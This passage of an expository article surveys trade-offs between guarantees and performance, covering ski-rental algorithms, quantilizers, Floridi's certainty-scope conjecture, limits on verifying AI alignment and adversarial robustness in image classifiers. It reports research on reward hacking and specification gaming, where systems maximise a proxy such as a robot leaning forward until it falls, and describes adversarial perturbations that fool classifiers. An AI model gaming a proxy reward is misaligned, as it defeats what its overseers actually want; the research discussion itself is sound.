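In each row the worst case is a season that ends on the day of purchase. If the season ends earlier, the skier has only rented and has paid the minimum. If it lasts longer, her total stays the same while the minimum rises towards 10. Kumar and colleagues call a rule's ratio under a correct forecast its consistency and its worst ratio under any forecast its robustness, and lower is better for both.

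Unless the skier decides at random, her rule amounts to choosing a day to buy, because until she buys she learns only that the season isn't over. Buying after day 10 is worse than buying on day 10 in both columns. If she guarantees never to pay more than 2.8 times the minimum, she therefore cannot buy before day 5, and she pays at least 14 when the forecast is right. Without the guarantee she could pay 10, so the inherent cost is 4. More accurate forecasts would not reduce it, because the guarantee has to hold even when the forecast is wrong. A guarantee of ten times the minimum costs nothing, since buying on day 1 meets it. No choice of day can guarantee less than 1.9 times the minimum.

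For a general price b, Kumar and colleagues let the skier choose a number λ between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less trust in the forecast. When the forecast predicts a long season, she rents for about λb days and then buys, at a total cost of about (1 + λ)b. If the forecast is right, the minimum cost was b, so she has paid about 1 + λ times the minimum. If the season ends just after she buys, renting throughout would have cost only about λb, so she has paid about 1 + 1/λ times the minimum. With λ = 0.5, the two bounds are 1.5 and 3. The exact figures for buying on day 5 are slightly lower because she has paid only four days' rent by then.

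A looser guarantee allows much better performance when the forecast is right. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), if the skier can buy at any moment, a rule guarantees a cost of at most r times the minimum if and only if it buys between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). The best possible consistency is then r/(r − 1). When a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays twice the minimum with r = 2, 50% more than the minimum with r = 3, and 10% more with r = 11.

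#### Why no rule does better

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that these bounds cannot be improved, as two earlier papers had also done for rules without chance. Take any such rule that costs at most 1 + λ times the minimum when the forecast is right, and give it a forecast of a very long season. To keep its cost that low, it must buy by day λb + 1 at the latest. Now let the season end on the day it buys. The rule has then paid at least

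1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1)

times the minimum, and this approaches 1 + 1/λ as the price of the skis grows. For b = 10 and λ = 0.4, the formula gives exactly the 2.8 in the table. Wei and Zhang call the trade-off "deeply intrinsic" to algorithms of this kind.

The same limit appears in a network problem where an algorithm sees the network only piece by piece and must choose points so that every link touches at least one of them. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves the limit with a star-shaped network, where choosing the outer points one at a time corresponds to renting and choosing the centre corresponds to buying.

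#### When the guarantee is cheaper

How much a guarantee lowers performance depends heavily on its details and on the information available. If the forecast is for fewer than 10 days, the skier can plan to buy on day 10. She pays the minimum if the forecast is right and at most 1.9 times the minimum if it is wrong, so the guarantee is free. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, noticed that the 2018 rule does not do this. With λ = 0.5, the rule has her wait until day 20 to buy, so she can pay 29, or 2.9 times the minimum, and she gains nothing in return when the forecast is right. Theorists had proved the rule optimal only when judged by its results under the least favourable forecast. The extra cost for short forecasts came from the method, and Li and colleagues removed it.

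The skier can also do better by choosing her buying day at random. With suitable probabilities, she can keep her expected cost within 3 times the minimum and pay only about 22% extra when the forecast is right, instead of 50%. Wei and Zhang proved that this cannot be improved either. But the guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average over her random choices. In an unlucky season she may buy on day 1 and pay ten times the minimum.

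Better information reduces the performance lost to a guarantee without weakening the guarantee. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) replaces the single predicted season length with a probability for each possible length. Suppose skis cost 30 days' rent, and the season will last either 20 or 60 days with equal probability. The 2018 rule with λ = 1/3 buys after about 10 days or waits until day 90, depending on the prediction, and costs about 40 on average either way. A skier who knows both probabilities can rent for 20 days and buy only if the season continues. She pays 20 or 50, an average of 35, and stays within the same worst-case limit. In Kim and Fan's experiments, such forecasts improved consistency by roughly 5–20% with the same guarantee.

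The trade-off remains, though. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures a rule's extra cost compared with the best plan for the true probabilities. It proves that any rule whose extra cost is on the order of √b when forecasts are perfect can incur an extra cost on the order of b log b when they are bad.

All these results measure how much the guarantee worsens performance when the forecast is right. A skier who cares about her average cost must also consider how often the forecast is wrong. Suppose that skis again cost 10 and that the season lasts one day whenever a forecast of a long season is wrong. Buying on day 1 always costs 10, while planning to buy on day 5 costs 14 in a long season and 1 in a short one. If more than about 31% of the forecasts are wrong, the skier who waits until day 5 has both the stronger guarantee and the lower average cost.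 The theorems also assume that she knows the prices and can recognise the end of the season. For many learned systems, nobody can define the possible losses as clearly.

### Limiting harms that nobody has listed

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a guarantee for cases where designers cannot list every harm they want to avoid. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human traders would do. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

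Suppose human traders would choose each of 1,000 plans equally often, and the most profitable plan crashes the market. A system that maximises profit chooses that plan every time, while the traders choose it one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it chooses the crashing plan one time in 100, ten times as often as the traders.

The same reasoning covers every possible harm. A quantilizer restricts itself to a fraction q of the distribution, so it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) the harm it does, then

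Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the traders. The designer never has to specify c, which is what makes the guarantee attractive. The price is a lower expected score. If the profits of the plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Rule for choosing | Expected profit | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
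| Imitate the traders (q = 1) | 50 | same as the traders |
| q = 0.5 | 75 | 2 times |
| q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 times |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 times |
| Always take the most profitable | 100 | none from this argument |

With evenly spread profits, a tenfold limit on harm reduces profit by only 5%. The loss is much larger when almost all the value lies in one rare action. If one plan earned 100 and the other 999 earned nothing, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would earn 1 on average. It would be a poor choice for the mathematician who needs one brilliant proof. If people would find that proof once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 100,000. MIRI accepts that quantilizers reduce the benefits of very capable systems along with the risks.

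This loss is inherent in the guarantee. To keep expected harm within 1/q times its original level for every possible harm, a system must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it originally was, since that action might cause all the harm. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those limits by giving the best actions as much probability as possible. A designer who knew which actions were harmful could forbid them and might lose much less.

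#### When the score is only a proxy

The calculation treats profit as the true goal. Often the score is only a proxy, an imperfect measure of what people want, and a system that maximises it may do badly on what they want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that the true reward can change direction at most once as a system optimises a proxy harder. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a peak and then decline. Past such a peak, limiting the optimisation improves the true reward.

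Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested this in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading proxies. Systems that maximised the proxy scored badly on the true goal in all three. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true score rewarded staying in motion and covering distance. The robot that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better on the true goal in every task.

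With q = 0.01, Carey's quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The theory assumes that the system can sample exactly from the right distribution, but Carey's quantilizers learned an approximation from a limited number of human games.

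#### What the harm bound assumes

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution does little harm to begin with, since ten times the risk that human traders take may be unacceptable. The bound also applies to total harm, without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose half of the traders' plans do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so their average net harm is zero. If the harmful plans are the more profitable half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only those and do a net harm of 100 each time. Carey shows that if the hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantilizer has no guarantee on its true score, while imitation still has one.

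MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a serious problem for agents that take many steps. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If the harms of the separate decisions add up, the total stays within ten times the human level. That limit no longer applies if the harm comes from the combination, as when a series of harmless-looking trades crashes the market. An agent could restore the limit by choosing a complete ten-step plan at the start, but it would need a trusted distribution over whole plans and could respond to events along the way only as the plan already specified.

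## Can a system with a very broad scope be guaranteed at all?

The skier could guarantee a limit on her costs because she could list every option and work out what each would cost. The makers of a chatbot can't list every input, because it accepts any text its users type. A pocket calculator never gets a sum wrong within its number of digits, but it can do nothing else. Many people suspect a general law that no system can have both a broad scope and a guarantee. If they are right, a general-purpose system could be fully guaranteed only if it stopped being general.

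### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, turned this suspicion into an inequality. He considers a system that maps each input x in a set I to an output in a set O, and compares that output with the correct one, Spec(x). The system's certainty is

C = 1 − (the highest probability of error on any input in I).

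A single input on which the system always errs therefore brings C down to zero, however well it does on the rest.

For scope he uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given piece of data. A million zeros have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high complexity, because a program can do little better than contain the whole record. The system's scope is S = K(I) + K(O). Floridi conjectures that there is a constant k, greater than 0 and less than 1, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

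C × S ≤ k.

He concludes that a system with perfect certainty can have a scope of at most k, and that a system with a scope above k must have some errors that no training or engineering can remove. The inequality implies something much stronger. If k were 0.5 and a system had a scope of 1,000 bits, C could be at most 0.0005, so there would be an input on which the system was wrong at least 99.95% of the time.

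Floridi offers supporting evidence but no proof. He contrasts Coq, a program that checks proofs written in a strict formal language, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that tackled a wide range of programming problems but whose answers needed testing. He also cites older theory on logical languages, program verification and machine learning. In a footnote he guesses that the conjecture will turn out to be an "empirical regularity", a pattern that holds in practice but isn't a theorem.

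The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. This does not show that such guarantees are impossible.

### Why the inequality fails

In *No Universal Hyperbola*, Generoso Immediato (2025) disproved the inequality as Floridi published it. Floridi had not said which of the two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity he meant, so Immediato dealt with both.

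In the prefix-free version, no valid program may be the beginning of another, so the computer can detect where each program ends. The empty program is the beginning of every program, so it is not valid, and valid programs have at least one bit. K(I) and K(O) are therefore at least 1 each, which makes S at least 2. Because k is less than 1, the inequality requires C to be less than one half. Any system that is right at least half the time on its worst input violates the inequality, including a calculator for single-digit sums, which is Floridi's example of a system with very little scope.

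The plain version allows the empty program, so this minimum disappears. Immediato instead relies on there being only finitely many programs shorter than any given length. This means that for any limit, some sets have a complexity above it. He picks such a set and defines the system as the function that returns the correct output for every input. C is then 1, and S can be as large as he likes. For example, suppose a lookup table stores a thousand random 100-digit numbers, each with its double. It never makes a mistake, and its scope is almost certainly over 300,000 bits, because no short program can print a random list.

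Immediato also points out that S is measured in bits, while k has no unit. If Floridi measured scope in gigabytes, the calculator's scope would be far below 1. That would remove the first contradiction but not the second, because S would still have no upper limit.

A defender of the conjecture might say that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive", a phrase Floridi never defines precisely. Immediato replies that excluding simple finite systems would also exclude the calculators and rule-based programs the conjecture was supposed to explain. Without a precise definition, the phrase could also come to cover only systems that make mistakes, which would make the claim that broad systems make mistakes true by definition.

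### What remains of the idea

The lookup table also shows that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of breadth. A few lines of code can list every possible text of up to a million characters, given enough time, so the input set of a chatbot that accepts all those texts has far lower complexity than the thousand random numbers. Floridi assumes that the great variety of prompts makes the complexity large, but Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard a set is to describe, not how much it contains.

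The idea behind the inequality is easier to defend. Immediato's perfect system exists as a mathematical function, but that doesn't help anyone build it. To fill in such a table for a chatbot, its makers would need the right answer to every question anyone might ask. For many requests, such as a speech for a friend's wedding, there is no single right answer, so nobody could write down Spec(x).

Broad scope makes a guarantee hard to give mainly when it includes tasks that nobody can specify. A large number of possible inputs doesn't cause this difficulty by itself. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program will always put any list of numbers in order, because "in order" has an exact meaning.

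If a given system starts to accept more inputs, its worst-case performance cannot improve, because the old worst input is still among them. This modest form of the trade-off is certainly true, but it only compares a system with itself. A different system may do as well on the larger set of inputs as the first did on the smaller one.

In an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Immediato objected that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers could never check whether a real system obeys the inequality. He asked for computable measures instead. Researchers might test a version of the inequality by counting the kinds of task a system accepts, including only tasks with agreed right answers, and keeping the training budget fixed. This version would predict that the lowest score on any kind of task falls as developers add more kinds. That prediction could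 well be wrong, since training on one kind of task often helps with another.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

Floridi draws part of his support from two theorems about verification. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none have. So no general method can determine, for example, whether an arbitrary program will ever print an insult.

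Both theorems are about methods that have to work for every program. For example, one simple program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number. A programmer who needs a guarantee can add a counter that ends the run after a million steps. The program is then certain to stop, though it may occasionally do so before reaching 1.

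Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning its outputs meet a given standard. However, developers can build models from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and require every model to halt. Melo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee should come from the design, because checking an arbitrary finished model may be impossible.

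Today's language models already halt, because each piece of text takes a limited amount of computing and developers cap the number of pieces. A tester could in principle try every input, but if a model distinguishes 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces each. The obstacle for these models is the amount of work, which is a different limit from those in Turing's and Rice's theorems.

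In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finite designs don't help if a system can rewrite itself. He agrees that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, although this may take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a property that holds now will survive the next modification. In his view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

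This proof, too, is about arbitrary modifications. A developer could accept only changes that come with a proof that the property still holds, and the system could then keep changing without losing its certificate. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. How much a system loses depends on how many useful changes nobody can prove safe, which his theorem does not estimate. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that worst-case results limit the prospect of one general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use, but does not infer that every restricted system is hard to verify.

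### Averages over all possible tasks

Floridi also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no method beats the others on average across all conceivable tasks. Suppose a program sees three photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and must label a fourth. If every way of labelling the four photographs is equally likely, the fourth is a cat half the time, whatever the first three were. Every method, including tossing a coin, is then right half the time on average.

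Floridi takes this to mean that a completely general system cannot have guaranteed performance on particular tasks unless its designer builds in special assumptions. But those assumptions may be very mild. The average gives a world in which labels are random the same weight as a world in which cats look like other cats. A general-purpose system can have an extremely broad scope and still cover only a tiny part of all conceivable tasks. It has to handle only the tasks that people actually set, and these share regularities, such as grammar and arithmetic, that a learner can use.

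Learning theory does connect breadth with certainty, but the connection is through the amount of data. Suppose a learner chooses from N candidate rules, fixed in advance, and finds one that fits all its training examples. To be 95% confident that the rule's error rate on similar data is below 1%, it is enough to have

(ln N + ln 20) / 0.01

independent examples. That is about 990 examples for a thousand candidates and about 1,680 for a million. A thousand times as many candidates therefore need only 70% more data for the same guarantee. The guarantee covers the average error on similar data, so it is weaker than Floridi's certainty, which depends on the worst input. But it shows that a learner can consider far more possibilities without becoming less certain, if someone supplies the extra examples.

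### Questions that a system cannot answer about itself

A more recent theorem seems closer to what Floridi had in mind. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- Some group of people trusts it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
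- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The idea behind the proof works for people too. Suppose Anna never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" "Yes" would be false because she didn't answer no, and "no" would be false because she did, so she has to stay silent. Ben, who trusts her, can work this out beforehand and correctly predict that she won't answer no.

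Panigrahy and Sharan put a similar question to an AI system, A. They write a program, G, that asks A whether G always stops. If A answers that it does, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer or declines, G stops at once. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If A answered that G stops, G would run forever and the answer would be false.
2. Because A is accurate, it does not give that answer.
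3. G therefore stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to learn that G stops, but A can never output that answer. The second step depends on trusting A's accuracy. This simple version assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. The full proof removes both assumptions by having the program examine a record of A's run instead of running A.

The result also holds for planning problems, and for checking whether a program will ever enter a state that someone has defined as harmful. It holds even if A's stated probabilities need only be right to within 0.25. In that case, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, but A must always decline to judge it. When the question is whether a program will stop within a time limit, A can reach the answer, but sometimes only slowly. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust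 A can easily prove will not stop within T steps, but A needs nearly T steps of its own to reach that answer.

The theorem is correct, but it shows little about how much performance a system must give up for a guarantee. G is a puzzle built around one particular system, A, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A also would not do better on G without the guarantee, at least if it always answers the same way. If A said that G does not stop, G would stop, so that answer would be false too. Since A cannot answer correctly, it gives up no performance by declining to answer.

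People have similar blind spots, since Ben would be as stuck as Anna if someone asked him her question. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that humans reason better in general. They also show that retraining would not end the problem, because a new version of A could learn the answer for the old G, but someone could then write a new G around the new version. Such puzzles might arise by accident, for example if a company asked an AI code reviewer to check a program that calls the reviewer. It would be sensible for the reviewer to decline, and it would lose very little coverage by doing so.

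### *The Alignment Trap*

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further, arguing that five independent mathematical results rule out AI that is both highly capable and safe. Two of the five are that developers cannot find a safe system and that they could not verify its safety if they did.

The first of these depends on a proof that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have no volume among all possible settings, much as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Training would then almost never reach a safe setting. In the proof, each network has a safety margin that must be at least ε. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε, which is false whenever the margin is larger than ε. The proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, so if the requirement is 1 cm and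 the margin is 5 cm, a small enough change leaves the margin close to 5 cm. The safe settings around such a network therefore have a nonzero volume.

Yao's own simulation supports this. Of 50,000 very simple systems he generated at random, 186 (0.372%) met his safety threshold, which allowed a hazard probability of up to 1%. If the set of systems meeting that threshold had no volume, random sampling should have found none. Rarity among random systems is also weak evidence about what training can produce, because training does not choose systems at random. Almost no random setting of a language model's parameters produces grammatical English, but developers routinely train models that write it.

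The claim about verification is better supported. Suppose a system behaves unsafely exactly when a logical formula with m yes/no variables is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of the variables. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is a classic problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. A verifier that could quickly check every possible system would provide such a method, so it probably does not exist.

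However, the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), the error rate of a system that fails on a single input. Yao says that a tolerance of one error in a billion, which he expects society to demand of powerful AI, falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, the proof stops applying to that tolerance once there are 30 or more variables, because 2^(−m) is then less than one in a billion. With 29 or fewer, the proof does apply, but a computer can simply try every combination, since there are at most about 537 million. For a complex system, the theorem shows that it is hard to rule out every failure, but not that it is hard to establish a failure rate below one in a billion. Testing for such a low rate would still take about three billion failure-free independent trials, by the rule of three.

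Yao defends his focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the hardness proof is about the worst system, and developers can choose which system to build. They can favour designs that are easier to verify, just as the programmer chose to add a counter.

Yao also makes a non-mathematical argument. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour. To make the result safe, he says, they would need training examples that cover all those rules, which they could produce only if they had the list. This is a serious objection to any promise that a chatbot will never do harm, but a much weaker one to guarantees of a single property that someone can state exactly. A developer can guarantee that a chatbot's answers never exceed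 500 words by cutting them off at that length. A bank can guarantee that an agent never spends more than $100 a day from an account by refusing any payment that would exceed the limit, even if the agent can read any email and attempt any task.

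## Does making an image classifier robust make it less accurate?

Image classifiers trained to be robust usually get more unchanged pictures wrong than ordinary classifiers do. After years of work, researchers still disagree about whether that loss is inherent or comes from the training method. Robust here means that no very small change to a picture alters its label. Like a spending limit that a bank enforces on an agent, this property has an exact meaning, and stating it doesn't require defining what a cat looks like.

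### Small changes that fool a classifier

A computer stores a picture as numbers for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to these numbers, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers who use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, usually limit the change to 8/255 per number, about 3% of the scale. People hardly notice such a change, but it can reduce the accuracy of an ordinary classifier to almost zero.

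Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At each step, the training algorithm searches for the permitted change that most increases the penalty for a wrong answer, then adjusts the parameters to lower the penalty on the changed picture. It therefore minimises the average worst-case penalty across all training pictures. The repeated searches make training slower.

Researchers report two scores for the classifier. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged test pictures that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three different limits on the adversary's changes. Their undefended network had an ordinary accuracy of 92.2%.

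| Limit on the change | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the images as well as the limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training with a limit of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% and left ordinary accuracy at 99.3–99.4%.

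### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also invented a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each example has a label, plus or minus with equal probability, and a list of numbers called features. The one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak, and each varies randomly around +η for a plus and −η for a minus, with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary may change every feature by up to 2η.

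Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. If an adversary subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature of a plus, the average moves from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an adversary.

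A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape this conflict. The theorem says that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The reason is easiest to see with 1,000 typical examples:

1. In about 50 unchanged examples, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. The classifier has to follow the weak features to get these right.
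2. With an ordinary accuracy of 99%, it can make only 10 mistakes. It therefore follows the strong feature in at most 10 of the 50 conflicts, or one in five.
3. The adversary now reverses the weak features in all 1,000 examples. In the 950 where the strong feature is right, it now conflicts with the weak ones.
4. These conflicts look exactly like the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most one in five. It gets at most 190 of them right.

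In the remaining 50 examples, all the features now point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right by occasionally choosing a label that none of the features point to, but this would cause far more mistakes on unchanged examples, so it cannot raise the limit.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
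| 99.9% | 1.9% |

If the owner requires 95% robust accuracy, the best possible ordinary accuracy falls from about 99.9% to 95%. More data would not prevent this loss, because the theorem applies even when the classifier's designer knows all the probabilities.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens with real pictures. Ordinary training teaches a network many faint patterns that help predict the label, and adversarial training makes it stop using them. In a small test on handwritten fives and sevens, the ordinarily trained model gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one relied on a few strongly related pixels. This supports the explanation for digits, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose on photographs.

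### Are the classes far enough apart?

The theorem needs an adversary strong enough to make examples of one class look like examples of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reject this premise for real pictures. They searched four image collections for the most similar pair of training pictures with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21, almost seven times the usual limit on an adversary's changes, 0.031. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was three times the limit after they left out three faulty examples out of 73,257.

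Yang and colleagues then proved that such distances allow a perfect classifier. If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each new picture the label of the nearest class. An adversary who moves a picture by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the label stays correct. The usual limits on how far an adversary can move a picture are well below half the measured distances, so they concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

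However, the proof needs the distance between all possible pictures of each class, and they could measure only the pictures in the collections. They acknowledge this problem, but it is more serious than they suggest. Among 50,000 examples from the artificial task with 10,000 weak features, even the closest two with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the adversary's 0.06. The same measurement would therefore make the classes look very far apart, even though no classifier can do well on both scores. This happens because any two examples made of thousands of partly random numbers differ a lot somewhere. The adversary can succeed by shifting the overall evidence, without turning one example into another. The distances therefore don't establish whether photographs resemble the artificial task.

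The experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence that part of the loss comes from the method. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one network's ordinary accuracy was 99.8% on its training pictures but 83.5% on new ones. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on the training pictures and 44% on new ones. The network was therefore large enough to be both accurate and robust on its training pictures, and its main failure was in generalizing to new ones.

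They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On the house numbers, with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both scores rose, the network without dropout had not reached the limit of what was possible.

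### Can more data remove the loss?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reject the theorem's implication that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. People hardly notice the permitted changes to an image, so a person who labels pictures well is both. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use faint patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with good accuracy, but not necessarily with the highest possible accuracy.

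Raghunathan and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on limited data. They illustrate this with a learner that has to fit a curve to a few points from a staircase. The simplest curve through the points is almost a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. The real steps are flat, so it is correct to require the curve to be flat close to each point too. But the curve has to bend to meet this requirement, and it ends up far from the staircase in places where the learner has no points.

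More points would correct those errors, and they don't need labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses the same staircase and notes that the ordinary curve is accurate enough to label the extra points. Learning from these points as well removes most of the loss in accuracy. This method is called robust self-training. For pictures, an ordinary network labels many new images, and adversarial training then uses them together with the original ones.

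Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training eliminates the loss of accuracy in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The proof assumes error-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data. They then tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures and a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
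| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures raised both of the robust network's scores by a large amount. The ordinary network also improved with the same pictures, so the gap in ordinary accuracy only narrowed, from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Training for robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy when the adversary could only rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. Training against these changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. A rotated picture of a ship is still a useful example of a ship, so this kind of robustness probably helps the network recognise new pictures.

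Other researchers have also attributed the loss to limits of the learner, such as too little data or too simple a model. According to Tsipras and colleagues, Schmidt and others showed in 2018 that a robust classifier may need many more examples than an ordinary one, even in a problem where unlimited data would allow both high accuracy and robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues describe work by Nakkiran (2019) in which a suitable classifier exists but the family of models is too simple to contain it. The loss is real for these learners, but it would disappear with more data in the first case or a larger model in the second. On both accounts, the features themselves do not make accuracy and robustness incompatible.

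More training data can increase or reduce the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on digits when there were few examples and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled pictures. In theoretical work by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, both patterns can occur in the same problem. When perturbations are small, the drop first grows and then shrinks as data increases, and it disappears with unlimited data. The drop remains if the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer.

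A recent theorem supports the view that large models suffer less. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider problems with two classes and place no limit on how complicated the classifier may be. They compare the boundary that a robust classifier draws between the classes with that of the most accurate classifier possible. For a perturbation limit ε, the two boundaries are at most on the order of √ε apart, or on the order of ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth enough, so the robust boundary approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks. But the theorem limits the distance between the boundaries, not the error rate, and a small shift in the boundary can still change many labels if many images lie close to it.

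### Proving that no small change alters the label

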